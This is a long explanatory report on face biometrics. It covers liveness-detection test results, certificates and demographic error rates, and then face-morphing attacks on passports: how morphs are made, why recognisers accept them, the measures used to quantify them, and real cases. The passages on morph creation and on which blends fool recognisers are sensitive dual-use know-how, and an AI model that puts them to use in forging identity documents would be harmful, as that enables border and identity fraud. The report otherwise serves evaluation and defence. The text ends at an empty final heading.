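The 2023 figures describe software that is now almost four years old, and no live person stood in front of a camera during the test. The rally, held at the Maryland Test Facility, is more recent and closer to actual use. Its presentation-attack track used 645 volunteers and three phones (an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7). DHS evaluated 12 passive and 6 active systems under aliases and set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. The false-alarm threshold was 5 per cent. Goals for active systems included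 an average transaction time of 20 seconds and a satisfaction rate of 95 per cent.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the number of systems that passed:

| Measure | Passive systems (of 12) | Active systems (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms at or below the threshold | 8, of which 3 met the goal | 2 |
| Missed attacks at or below the threshold | 1 | 3, of which 1 met the goal |
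| Every threshold met | 1 | 1 |

Most passive systems rarely flagged genuine users but failed to stop attackers. The exception was Paravision's, which missed 1.7 per cent of attacks in its worst category and flagged about 0.5 per cent of genuine users. Incode's was the next-best passive system, with a miss rate that Paravision puts at eight times its own, or roughly 14 per cent.

The active systems raised more false alarms with honest users. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, met every threshold, with 3.3 per cent of attacks missed, 4.8 per cent false alarms, 93 per cent satisfaction and an average transaction of 23 seconds. Identy.io's product missed no attack in any class, beat the 20-second goal and had the highest satisfaction, but failed the false-alarm threshold. Its false-alarm rate was 3.4 per cent on Android and about 6 per cent on iPhones, and the published result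 is the worse of the two.

The American company Aware entered both tracks. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, its active system stopped every attack in Classes A and B, so its misses must have come from Class C. Its passive system stopped every Class C attack but fell short of the threshold, so at least one Class A or B attack got past it. The classes rank attacks by cost to the attacker, but more expensive attacks are not necessarily harder for software to detect. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a product certified against masks will also stop photographs.

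Paravision's result supports its conclusion that passive detection need no longer be the weaker option, but only for its own product. Its eleven passive competitors in the test all exceeded the permitted miss rate. Paravision's claim to be about ten times faster than the best active system compares the 2.3 seconds its software needs to analyse a picture with a 23-second figure that includes the time the user spends taking one.

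The DHS tests don't clearly show whether products improved between 2024 and 2025, because the limits for passing changed. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that no active system met the benchmark for false alarms in the 2024 test, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, where their rates ran from 3.5 to 58.6 per cent. Two active systems passed in 2025, but the limit on false alarms had risen from 3 to 5 per cent, so Idemia's 4.8 per cent would have failed a year earlier. The limit on missed attacks was also 3 per cent in 2024, and it must have been higher in 2025 because a system with a rate of 3.3 per cent passed.

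The named results are also skewed towards good performers, because companies decide whether to reveal their aliases and those with good results have the most reason to. The active system with the worst result in every category is identified only as PAD-A 6.

### Dim light and different phones

Passive systems had an advantage in these tests because they received pictures already taken. Howard and colleagues, who work for the laboratory behind the DHS tests and for DHS itself, examined how much the picture affects the results. In September 2024 they photographed 634 paid volunteers with the same three models of phone. In two scenarios a member of staff guided the volunteer, first under office lighting and then under very dim light. In the third, an app took the selfie automatically and the volunteer had no help.

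The testers ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors, which the vendors had configured to flag 1 per cent of genuine users. A detector passed if it flagged fewer than 3 per cent of them on every phone. Seven of the nine passed in office light, four with the app, and one in dim light. One detector made no errors in office light, but in dim light it flagged 66 per cent of genuine users on the iPhone and 4 per cent on the Samsung.

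The researchers modelled the odds of a false alarm (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) to separate the effect of the scenario from the effects of the detector and the phone. The app doubled the odds compared with office light, and dim light roughly quadrupled them. A typical detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent in office light would therefore reach 2.8 per cent with the app and 5.4 per cent in dim light. The odds varied almost as much between phones as between vendors.

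The effect of dim light is convincing, because staff guided the volunteers in the same way as in office light. The app's effect is less clear, because the light in that scenario was also a warmer colour, and the app used Apple's face-finding software on the iPhone and Google's on the others, which cropped the pictures differently. Some of the doubling may come from these changes rather than from the lack of a helper.

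Howard and colleagues measured only false alarms, but they argue that these can also weaken security. Honest users vastly outnumber attackers, so an operator receives far more complaints about rejections than about fraud and may loosen the detector until the complaints stop. Loosening it to reduce false alarms in dim bedrooms also makes it miss more attacks in daylight.

### Whether certificates predict performance in the field

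Most buyers never see results like these and rely on a laboratory's certificate. The best-known laboratory is iBeta, an American company that tests products at vendors' expense and has its own three levels of attack. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) explains that Level 1 testers make 150 attacks with each species of fake and 50 genuine presentations, and spend no more than eight hours on each species. The people whose faces they copy cooperate by supplying high-quality photos and videos. The test is more demanding in this respect, since few criminals get such good material from their victims.

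The samples are nevertheless small. A detector that misses 2 per cent of one kind of attack would still catch all 150 attacks about one time in twenty. The evidence on false alarms is weaker still. A product that wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine users would pass one batch of 50 without any errors about one time in thirteen. According to Paravision, iBeta allows no missed attacks but often allows false alarms of up to 15 per cent, and its public letters confirm only that the product passed. Every active system that failed the rally's 5 per cent threshold might therefore have qualified for a certificate, unless its false alarm rate was above 15 per cent.

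Identy.io's results allow a rough comparison between iBeta's laboratory tests and the rally. Its technology missed no attacks and raised no false alarms in iBeta's tests at Levels 1 and 2. In the rally it again missed no attacks but flagged about 6 per cent of genuine iPhone users. In this case the laboratory tests predicted how well the technology would detect attacks but not how often it would flag genuine users. This makes sense, because a laboratory can reproduce a mask more easily than hundreds of strangers using an unfamiliar app.

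Incode's passive system missed too many attacks in the rally, and two to three months later its product passed iBeta's Level 3 with no errors of either kind. Incode says its product improved because it retrained its models. That may be right, but the two tests differ in their attacks, users and thresholds, so the certificate cannot show that the retrained product would pass the rally.

A certificate also covers less than buyers may think. iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* name the exact software version and device, because the device affects the result. Howard and colleagues found variation between phones, which supports naming the device. If a vendor updates its software every month, or its customers use many models of phone, some customers will soon be using a combination of software and phone that no laboratory has tested.

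SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) argues that deploying a system to meet compliance requirements, without independent evaluation, gives no assurance of acceptable performance. SAIC, the contractor whose laboratory carries out the DHS tests, also sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The paper reports that in the 2024 demonstration DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of a document checker, a face recogniser and an attack detector. The median combination accepted only 46 per cent of genuine users, and fewer than 1 per cent of combinations met the targets for both security and convenience. Errors accumulate across the checks, so if each of three checks independently passes 95 per cent of honest people, 14 per cent of them fail at least one.

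Independent tests are also limited because the attackers are staff following a protocol, while a real fraudster can keep experimenting until something works. A government test is a better guide than a certificate to how products rank and how they treat honest users, but an operator cannot use either to predict how much fraud it will suffer.

### Who gets the false alarms

A false alarm can deny someone a bank account or a benefit, so it matters whether some groups get more of them. The clearest difference in the DHS tests is by age. In 2024 older users had significantly higher false-alarm rates in 10 of 12 combinations of active system and phone type. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* puts the error rate of active systems at 9 per cent for people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent for those aged 46 and over. Paravision says DHS again reported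 higher error rates among older users for some active systems in 2025.

Passive systems did not show this pattern consistently in 2024, when only one or two of the 15 had a significant difference for each demographic group. If ageing skin were the main cause, passive software should have shown the gap too, so the likelier explanation is how people interact with the app. Older people may find it harder to follow the prompts or hold the phone as the app expects. If so, an operator could allow them more time or offer an appointment with a member of staff, without making the detector less strict for everyone.

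The evidence on skin tone is more reassuring but more limited. In the 2024 test, active systems showed no consistent difference in false alarms by gender, race or skin tone. In NIST's 2023 test, Ngan and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that it flagged about 3 per cent of white men, then compared other groups at the same threshold. Results varied by algorithm, with no obvious trend against any one group. But they recorded race and sex, which are poor substitutes for skin tone, and they called the comparison a first-order analysis rather than a main aim of the test.

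Even without a general trend, a particular product may be unfair to some groups. One detector may flag dark-skinned users more often and another light-skinned users, and the two biases will cancel out in a summary of the market. A large study of complete remote identity systems suggests that this happens. According to Digital Government Hub, a library of resources for public agencies, the study tried five commercial systems on 3,991 people and found that two were equitable and two performed worse for certain groups. Since it tested the whole process, the document check or the face recogniser may have caused the differences, rather than the attack detector.

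Dim light is the condition most likely to disadvantage people with dark skin, because the camera receives less light from their faces. Howard and colleagues measured their volunteers' skin with a colour meter but reported false alarms by detector, phone and scenario, not by skin tone. Their data could probably show whether the nine detectors disadvantage people with dark skin in dim light. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies authentication products, includes an evaluation of demographic differences in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), but vendors may skip it.

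By comparison, the differences between phones are large and well documented. Cheaper phones tend to have worse cameras, so a detector that depends on the camera may disadvantage poorer users even if it works equally well for all skin tones. The DHS tests used recent phones from three leading brands, so they could not have shown this effect.

### Attacks that the tests did not include

New kinds of artefact keep appearing. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), for example, presents a dataset for measuring how well detectors identify nylon masks. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues describe an arms race in which detectors that work on one generation of attacks routinely do worse on the next.

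They propose starting from large general-purpose models, because training on huge collections of images and text has taught these models about the visual world in general, not just one dataset of fake faces. They tested 16 multimodal language models and 30 image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, and adapted some of them to the task. The adapted models set new records on datasets they had not been trained on. However, the four presentation-attack datasets date from about 2012 to 2017 and consist of printed photographs and screen replays. The experiment is good evidence that such models cope with unfamiliar cameras and lighting, but it does not show that they would recognise a new type of mask.

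Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, describe an attack that uses an old theatrical illusion to overlay a reflected image of another person's face on the attacker's own, so that the camera records a mixture. The result resembles a morph but forms in front of the camera instead of in a photo file, so the attack fits neither of the usual categories. They report that it deceived five openly available face recognisers, three presentation attack detectors and four morph detectors, with varying success.

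No living people took part in the experiment, which weakens its claim about presentation attack detectors. The researchers instead displayed faces on a laptop screen and treated these as the genuine users. The detectors accepted more than 93 per cent of them, although a photograph on a screen is one of the simplest presentation attacks and should be rejected. The detectors were therefore weak to begin with, and their failure against the new illusion is little evidence of how the best commercial products would perform. The researchers had also trained two of the three detectors themselves, and they tested no cameras that measure depth directly. They suggest that the illusion could get past a challenge such as a head turn, but this still needs a trial with real people.

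## The 2014 "magic passport" experiment and why one photograph can match two people

None of the detectors in the US tests would stop a traveller with a morphed passport, because the traveller's face is genuine. Long before anyone tested the idea, specialists suspected that a recogniser could match one stored portrait with two people. According to *Face Morphing Attacks* (Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues, 2019), two speakers raised the problem at a biometrics conference in 2004, and a draft ISO/IEC standard mentioned morphed faces as a vulnerability in 2009. Three researchers at the University of Bologna first showed that the attack works in 2014.

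### The experiment and its successors

In *The Magic Passport*, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) asked whether face recognition software would accept two men on a passport issued to one of them. They introduced the question with a story about a criminal who wants to take a flight but would be arrested if he used his own passport, so he asks a friend for help.

*On the Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Towards Morphed Face Attacks*, by Scherhag, Raghavendra and colleagues, describes a test with ten subjects and two commercial recognisers. *Morphing Attack Detection*, by Raja, Ferrara and colleagues (2020), lists 12 morphs. Live images of both contributors scored highly against the morphed photograph, according to University of Twente's *Face morphing*. A test this small can prove that an attack is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often the attack succeeds. The researchers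 also used a recogniser's scores to select the morphs, which favoured the attack.

In 2016 the same group made 80 morphs and asked both people and software to judge them. *Humans Vs. Algorithms* reports that 44 border guards accepted 75 per cent of the morphs and 543 lay people accepted 58 per cent. The guards also accepted slightly more of the genuine pairs (92 per cent against 88), so part of the gap may be because they were more lenient in general.

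Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, later tested these 80 morphs and several larger sets on three commercial recognisers that had performed among the best in NIST's tests. They used the thresholds the vendors specify for a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, the rate the EU border agency Frontex recommends for automated gates. The table gives the share of morphs that matched both contributors.

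| Set of morphs | Number | Recogniser 1 | Recogniser 2 | Recogniser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 set | 80 | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| Portraits reduced to fit a passport chip | 2,175 | 99% | 94% | 85% |
| Blends that favour one contributor | 100 | 78% | 60% | 50% |
| Mixed blends, compared with photographs in the style of a border gate | 2,045 | 69% | 51% | 46% |

The first two sets contain equal blends of both faces, which are the easiest for a recogniser to match with both people. The last set is the best guide to a real border, because its comparison pictures have the uneven lighting of a gate. In that set, equal blends matched both contributors 80 per cent of the time on average and unequal ones 32 per cent. An attacker cannot simply choose the equal blend, because the applicant must also get the portrait past an official. A morph that leans towards the applicant looks more convincing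 at the passport office but works less well for the other person at the gate.

It is uncertain whether briefing officials would help. Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues (2019), in *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks*, cite an experiment by Robertson and colleagues in which people accepted 68 per cent of equal blends before a briefing and 21 per cent afterwards. But David Robertson told a workshop in May 2026 that teaching people about morphs had improved their performance by only 10 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. He recommended choosing officers who are naturally good at comparing unfamiliar faces.

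### How two portraits become one

The 2019 survey by Scherhag and colleagues divides ordinary morphing into three steps. Software finds matching features in both portraits, such as the eyes and mouth, shifts both faces towards a shared shape so that these features line up, and then averages the colours. If the faces do not line up exactly, the average contains faint double edges and shadows, often around the irises, hair and ears, which officials and detectors can look for.

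Newer methods skip the alignment. They use a generative model, a neural network that produces pictures, to represent each face as a code. Researchers average the two codes, and the network draws a face from the result. Early attempts were much less successful than ordinary blends of the same photographs. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), on each of three recognisers, fewer than one in ten generated morphs matched both contributors. Ordinary blends did so 58 to 89 per cent of the time on the two stronger recognisers.

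Generative models soon closed most of the gap with ordinary blending. Ferrara and Franco quote results in which 65 per cent of the morphs from one generative model matched both people on a leading recogniser, rising to 94 per cent after researchers optimised the pictures to preserve both identities. Ordinary blending reached 100 per cent in the same test. More recent methods use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise from it in small steps. *Greedy-DiM* (2024) reports a method whose morphs matched both contributors 93 to 96 per cent of the time on three openly available recognisers. Careful blends already deceived recognisers, so generative models have not made morphs much better at it. Their advantage is that they draw the picture afresh, without the double edges of a blend. Biometric Update reports that researchers at the May 2026 workshop considered diffusion morphs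 the hardest to detect.

### The midpoint calculation

An idealised calculation shows why a recogniser accepts such a picture. Many recognisers compare templates, which are lists of numbers, by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Since only direction matters, each arrow can be given length 1.

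A good recogniser gives unrelated people nearly perpendicular templates, so let the first contributor's template be (1, 0) and the second's (0, 1). Their similarity is 0, and no sensible threshold would treat them as one person. Averaging the two gives (0.5, 0.5), and scaling that to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71). This midpoint lies 45 degrees from each contributor's template, so its similarity with each is 0.71.

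No template matches both people better than the midpoint between theirs, because moving towards one contributor means moving away from the other. *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021) states the general rule that if the contributors' templates are separated by an angle θ, the ideal morph has a similarity of cos(θ/2) with each. Contributors who already look alike have closer templates, so the morph matches both of them better. If their templates have a similarity of 0.3, the midpoint has a similarity of 0.81 with each.

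A traveller's face at the gate never looks exactly as it does in the reference picture. Suppose a live photo scores 0.7 against its owner's reference because of differences in lighting or age that are unrelated to the other contributor. Its score against the midpoint is then 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.5. With an illustrative threshold of 0.4, the gate opens for both contributors, while a stranger still scores about 0.

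| Live photo against its owner's own reference | Live photo against the midpoint | Decision on the morph at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | Reject |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | Accept |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | Accept |

A more accurate recogniser gives honest travellers higher scores, which moves them down the table. Someone whose live photo scores 0.9 against their own passport photo scores 0.64 against the midpoint, which is further above the 0.4 threshold than before. The gate accepts people on their own passports but rejects them on a morph only if their ordinary score is between 0.4 and 0.57. Better software leaves fewer people in that range, so it helps the two contributors pass as well as reducing rejections of honest travellers.

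With the same figures, if nearly all honest travellers scored 0.9, an operator could raise the threshold to 0.7, reject the morph and still accept almost everyone else. Greater accuracy therefore helps operators resist morphs only if they raise the threshold. In practice, operators and testers usually set it by the false match rate among strangers, who score far below any morph.

*Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) offers some support for the remedy. It reports that a stricter threshold stopped essentially all the morphs in its test but gave up some of the recognisers' gains in accepting genuine users. However, those morphs came from an early generative model and were already weak. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, one recogniser had matched only 2 per cent of them with both contributors.

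Real morphs fall short of the midpoint because nobody has an exact way to turn a chosen template back into a picture. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) calls the ideal template "in principle only a theoretical construct", although it predicts good approximations. Each recogniser also arranges faces in its own way, so a picture close to the midpoint for one may be far from it for another. The morph detector in *Face Re-morphing* (2026) relies partly on the in-between scores that Ngan and Grother suggest investigators look for.

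An imperfect match is often good enough to be accepted. In an example from the 2019 survey, a commercial recogniser with a threshold of 0.5 gave photographs of both contributors scores of at least 0.75 against a morph. That product's scores may not be cosines, but the pattern is what the calculation predicts.

### Counting the morphs that match both people

Researchers summarise these results with the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both contributors. For M morphs, a threshold τ and scores S₁ and S₂ for the two contributors:

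MMPMR = (number of morphs for which the lower of S₁ and S₂ exceeds τ) ÷ M

Two people can share a passport only if both of them score above the threshold when compared with its photograph. Suppose the two contributors to each of four morphs score 0.62 and 0.58, 0.81 and 0.37, 0.49 and 0.51, and 0.35 and 0.66. At a threshold of 0.4, only the first and third morphs work for both people, so the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR) is 50 per cent. The second morph has an average score of 0.59, but the system would reject its second contributor.

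Researchers who have several live pictures of each person must also decide what counts as a match. One version of the measure counts a morph as successful if each contributor matches it on at least one attempt, much like a gate that keeps taking photographs until one succeeds. A stricter version requires every attempt to match. The same morphs can therefore produce quite different percentages, so readers comparing two studies need to know which version each used.

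MMPMR can also make a bad recogniser look good, since software that rejects everybody has an MMPMR of zero. Scherhag and colleagues therefore propose a relative rate, which amounts to the MMPMR plus the false non-match rate. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022), a set of NIST slides, gives both errors for several recognisers, with each threshold set so that one in 10,000 pairs of strangers matches. The last column adds the two errors.

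| Recogniser | Genuine pairs rejected | Morphs matching both contributors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercore (Japan) | Under 1% | 24% | Under 25% |
| Tinkoff (Russia) | 2.4% | 11% | 13.4% |
| A recogniser for general use | 1.2% | 39% | 40.2% |
| A recogniser designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% | 16.0% |

The morph-resistant recogniser would have turned away one honest traveller in nine, which no busy airport would accept. Adding the two error rates makes it look better than Cybercore's, but the sum treats rejected travellers and accepted morphs as equally common. Since morphs are rare, an airport would have to weigh each error by how often it occurs and how much harm it does.

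These susceptibility figures are lower than those Ferrara and Franco measured, for at least two reasons. NIST's threshold allows only a tenth as many false matches, and the morphs were different. Like a missed-attack rate, an MMPMR measured on one set of attacks does not apply to another.

### Fewer errors, similar susceptibility

NIST plots each recogniser's miss rate on ordinary photographs against its MMPMR. Lower is better for both, but in the 2022 slides the recognisers with the lowest miss rates tended to accept more morphs.

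By May 2026 NIST had seven years of results for recognisers from Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Mei Ngan's graphs showed that their miss rates had fallen markedly, while their susceptibility to morphs had improved little, if at all. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* also reports her finding that the most accurate recognisers are still highly susceptible. One would expect this from the midpoint calculation. Developers compete to reject fewer honest people at a fixed false match rate, and a recogniser can get much better at that without getting better at telling a face from a blend that contains half of it.

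The 2020 study of generated and blended morphs found a stronger relationship between accuracy and vulnerability, with more accurate recognisers being more vulnerable. On one kind of blend, an accurate recogniser matched 83 per cent of morphs with both contributors, while an older, weaker one matched 22 per cent. The older software seems more resistant partly because it often fails to recognise people at all. Once recognisers accept nearly every genuine pair of photos, further gains in accuracy can increase their vulnerability less, which may be why NIST's recent trend is flat.

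At the same workshop Annalisa Franco, one of the three Bologna researchers, was somewhat more hopeful. Her early results suggested that recognition systems were getting better at dealing with morphs, although the morphs were improving too. Her results may conflict less with NIST's than they seem to, because she used a different measure and looked at morphs across several systems. NIST's record is better evidence of the trend because it covers the same developers over seven years.

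### The Morphing Attack Potential table

Ferrara, Franco, Maltoni and colleagues proposed a measure called Morphing Attack Potential (MAP) in a 2022 paper of the same name, because an attacker rarely knows which recogniser a border uses and may get several tries. The Mated Morph Presentation Match Rate (MMPMR) covers only one recogniser at a time. MAP is a table whose rows are numbers of attempts and whose columns are numbers of recognisers. Each cell gives the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least that many attempts on at least that many recognisers. MAP appears in the ISO/IEC morphing standard, ISO/IEC 20059:2025.

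An invented test with four morphs shows how to fill the table. Each contributor makes three attempts on each of two recognisers, A and B. Each entry below gives the first contributor's number of successful attempts, then the second's.

| Morph | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Morphs 1, 2 and 3 each match both people at least once on recogniser A, so the top left cell is three out of four, or 75 per cent. Only morph 1 also does this on recogniser B, so the cell beside it is 25 per cent. The rows for two and three attempts are filled in the same way.

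| Successful attempts by each contributor | At least one recogniser | Both recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 75% | 25% |
| At least 2 | 50% | 25% |
| All 3 | 25% | 0% |

The figures fall from top to bottom as matches must be more reliable, and from left to right as the morph must work on more products. Morphs that pass the strictest test, at the bottom right, are the most dangerous because they would probably work at a border whose equipment the attacker has never seen. None of the four morphs here passes it, though Morph 1 comes close, as its second contributor fails to match only once, on recogniser B.

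The formula published by Ferrara and colleagues counts the recognisers separately for each contributor, so a morph can be counted in the first column when recogniser A accepts only one person and recogniser B accepts only the other. On that basis, the two could not share a passport at a single gate, though they might if they travelled through different countries.

Ferrara and colleagues applied the method to 5,748 morphs, using four openly available recognisers and ten gate photographs of each contributor. They found that 39.6 per cent of morphs matched both people at least once on at least one recogniser, and 1.3 per cent did so on all four. When all ten photographs had to match, these shares fell to 7.6 per cent and zero. The low shares offer little reassurance, because three of the four recognisers wrongly rejected between 27 and 31 per cent of genuine pairs and would be useless at a border.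 Ferrara and colleagues therefore recommend including only recognisers of similar, acceptable accuracy in the table.

A MAP table is more useful for assessing morphs than for assessing any product, because its columns count recognisers without identifying them. Researchers can use it to rank morphing methods by the danger they pose. An airport choosing between two suppliers needs each supplier's MMPMR, measured on a varied set of morphs at the threshold the airport intends to use.

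### Whether recognisers that separate twins would stop morphs

NIST has suggested that the morphing problem could be solved without detecting morphs. Biometric Update quotes the agency's hope that if developers concentrate on telling twins apart, "the morphing problem may naturally go away". Ordinary accuracy tests give developers little reason to do this, because identical twins are a tiny fraction of the people in them. NIST has therefore set up a separate twins demonstration among its recognition tests, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*.

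The midpoint calculation supports the hope. Suppose the reference photos of two twins score 0.8 against each other, and each twin's live photo scores 0.9 against their own reference. One twin's live photo then scores about 0.72 against the other's passport. The operator needs a threshold between 0.72 and 0.9, say 0.8, to reject that twin and still accept the rightful owner. A morph of two unrelated people scores only 0.64 with either of them, well below that threshold. For a morph to reach 0.8, the two people in it would have to score nearly 0.6 against each other, and at the earlier threshold of 0.4 they could already use each other's unaltered passports. Close relatives might still succeed with a morph, but a criminal could no longer use one with just any passable lookalike.

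The recogniser in this example is very hard to build, however, because it must give honest travellers scores close to 0.9 even when the passport portrait is nearly ten years old and the gate is badly lit. Morphs exploit this tolerance for change. If one honest traveller in 20 scores below 0.8, a gate handling 10,000 people a day will reject 500 of them. In NIST's 2022 results, the recogniser designed to resist morphs had this problem of rejecting honest travellers.

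The stored portraits may also limit how well software can tell similar faces apart. Software that distinguishes twins probably has to rely on small details, such as moles, scars and skin texture, which a passport portrait may not record. The international specification for passport photographs sets a minimum of 90 pixels between the eyes, and compression to fit the chip removes fine detail. A phone that enrols its owner with its own camera could store much more detail, but people can share a phone without morphing a picture.

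The approach would still work on morphed passports already in circulation, which changing how offices collect photographs would not. Busch and colleagues noted in 2019 that such passports could turn up at European borders for at least ten years after every EU country began taking the photographs itself, and for longer from countries outside the EU. But NIST's seven-year record shows no sign that developers are close to such a recogniser, so border agencies would be unwise to wait for one.

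## Morphed passports found in use

In 2013, before the Bologna researchers had published their experiment, the German Federal Police discovered a British passport with a blended portrait laminated over the owner's photo, according to the white paper *Facial morphing* (2019). The chip presumably still held the original picture, so the morph could deceive an officer looking at the page but not a gate reading the chip. If the issuing office itself accepts a morph, the page and the chip both contain it. By 2019 at least four European countries had reported genuine passports with morphs in them.

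### A politician's face in a German passport

The German activist group Peng! obtained the best-known of these passports. In September 2018 it blended a portrait of one of its members with one of Federica Mogherini, then in charge of EU foreign policy, and used the image to apply for a passport. The passport office issued a genuine document. Busch (2022), in *Face Image Morphing*, cites the case as evidence that morphing is a real problem.

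Mogherini's fame did little to protect the office. People recognise a familiar face across very different pictures, but a clerk handling an application only has to decide whether the portrait looks like the applicant. The applicant's own face made up part of this portrait, and the clerk had no reason to look for anyone else's.

The case is evidence only about the passport office. Mogherini was presumably not an accomplice and never meant to travel on the document, so nobody learned whether the morphed photograph would have got her through a border gate. In 2020 Germany passed a law to keep uncontrolled and printed photographs out of passport applications, Biometric Update reported at the time. That law led to Germany's 2025 rule on passport photographs.

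### Slovenian passports for Albanian travellers

In Slovenia, the people behind the morphs were selling them. In 2020, several passengers on one flight passed through automated gates on passports with morphed portraits. A Polish border guard then noticed one of these passengers, and the authorities caught others from the flight. Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry described the events at a NIST conference in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). By September 2021, the airport police in Ljubljana had detected more than 40 cases in twelve months, according to Busch's slides.

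A crime group ran the scheme for Albanian clients. In written answers to the audience, published in NIST's *International Face Performance Conference (IFPC) 2022* (2022), Torkar explained that the group looked for a Slovenian citizen who resembled each client. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that clients could buy the passport together with an itinerary to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw. They paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros and sought refugee status in Canada, so the passport only had to work for one journey.

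Forty clients at those prices would have brought in between 600,000 and 1.2 million euros, before the group paid the Slovenians and the airlines. Smuggling along this route was also an established business. In 2018 DW, the German broadcaster, reported 39 arrests in a crackdown on smugglers who had helped a thousand Albanians enter Britain, the United States and Canada on falsified EU documents, for at least 8,000 euros each. The morphing scheme's lowest price was nearly twice that, but its clients got genuine documents.

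Accounts differ on who applied for the passports. According to Busch's slides, Albanian citizens applied, but Science Norway, which interviewed him, reports that the passport belonged to the Slovenian. The fingerprints support the second account. A passport chip can hold prints of both index fingers as well as the portrait. During the investigation, the police obtained two of the passports and found that the stored prints matched the real owner's, which Torkar said helped to prosecute the Slovenian.

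A morphed portrait stored with the owner's fingerprints is hard to explain unless the owner took part. A lost or stolen passport would contain an ordinary portrait of its owner, and one issued to an impostor who applied in the owner's name would contain the impostor's fingerprints.

A fingerprint check at the gate would also have exposed the travellers, because the portrait matched them but the owner's fingerprints would not have. Busch asked Torkar whether anyone had checked fingerprints in Poland when the cases came to light. Torkar said yes, but then described the later investigation, so it is unclear whether fingerprints played any part in the first arrest. Not every country can rely on fingerprints, because the portrait is the only biometric that the international specification requires.

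According to Torkar, the police identified the user and the owner of every passport and confirmed that all the pictures were morphs. Few other counts are as well supported. Johannes Merkle, who has worked with Busch on morph detection, asked at the same conference how an officer could tell whether a software alarm was false, but the published answers do not address his question. One way to check is to identify both people whose faces were combined, but that takes a criminal investigation.

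### How common the fraud is

Estimates of the number of morphed passports vary widely, but two sources give similar figures. Busch's 2022 slides mention more than 1,000 reported cases, and Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe have discovered over 1,000. These are probably the same estimate, since Busch is Science Norway's main source. Neither source breaks the total down by country.

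A survey by iMARS, an EU-funded research project on morphing and document fraud, found much smaller numbers. It covered 20 agencies in 19 countries, including passport offices, border authorities and police forces. About half had never discovered a morph and the rest had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. That makes a total of at most about 50.

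| Who counted | Period | Morphs found |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian police | 12 months to September 2021 | More than 40 |
| Busch | Up to 2022 | More than 1,000 |
| iMARS survey of 20 agencies | Not limited | None at about half, one to five at each of the others |
| Audience poll at NIST's 2020 conference | Previous five years | 1 to 10 for 61% of respondents, 51 to 500 for 10%, more than 500 for 15% |

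Some of the gap probably comes from who answered. No agency in the iMARS survey reported close to Slovenia's 40 cases, so the survey seems to have missed the best-documented cluster in Europe. The conference poll may have counted cases more than once, because it asked about the respondent's "country or organization" and several people from one agency could each have reported the same 500 cases. Different definitions may also contribute. Some agencies in the iMARS survey had recorded over a hundred cases of other kinds of image manipulation, so a count that included retouched portraits as well as morphs would be much higher.

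Even a perfect count of detected morphs would not give the total, because nobody has measured the catch rate at real borders. If the count of 1,000 is right, there have been 2,000 morphs if checkers catch half of them, and 100,000 if they catch one in a hundred. Science Norway reports that no one knows how many have gone undetected.

Detected cases also come in clusters. Slovenia has a large number partly because a guard in another country noticed one passenger and an investigation followed. If the guard had missed that passenger, the Slovenian figure for that flight might have been zero, even with the same number of morphs in circulation. An agency may report no cases because there are no morphs or because nobody looks for them. Løvåsdal (2022), in *Morphing Attack Detection Capabilities of Human Examiners*, recalls that some staff she invited to take part in research did not know what morphing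 was.

A passport office could get a better estimate by inviting 10,000 randomly chosen passport holders to be photographed again and comparing the new pictures with the stored ones. If it found no morphs, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about three in 10,000. In a country that issues a million passports a year, up to 300 of them could still be morphs. People who had lent their faces to a smuggler would be the least likely to come, so the office would have to follow up the absentees.

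### How well people spot morphs

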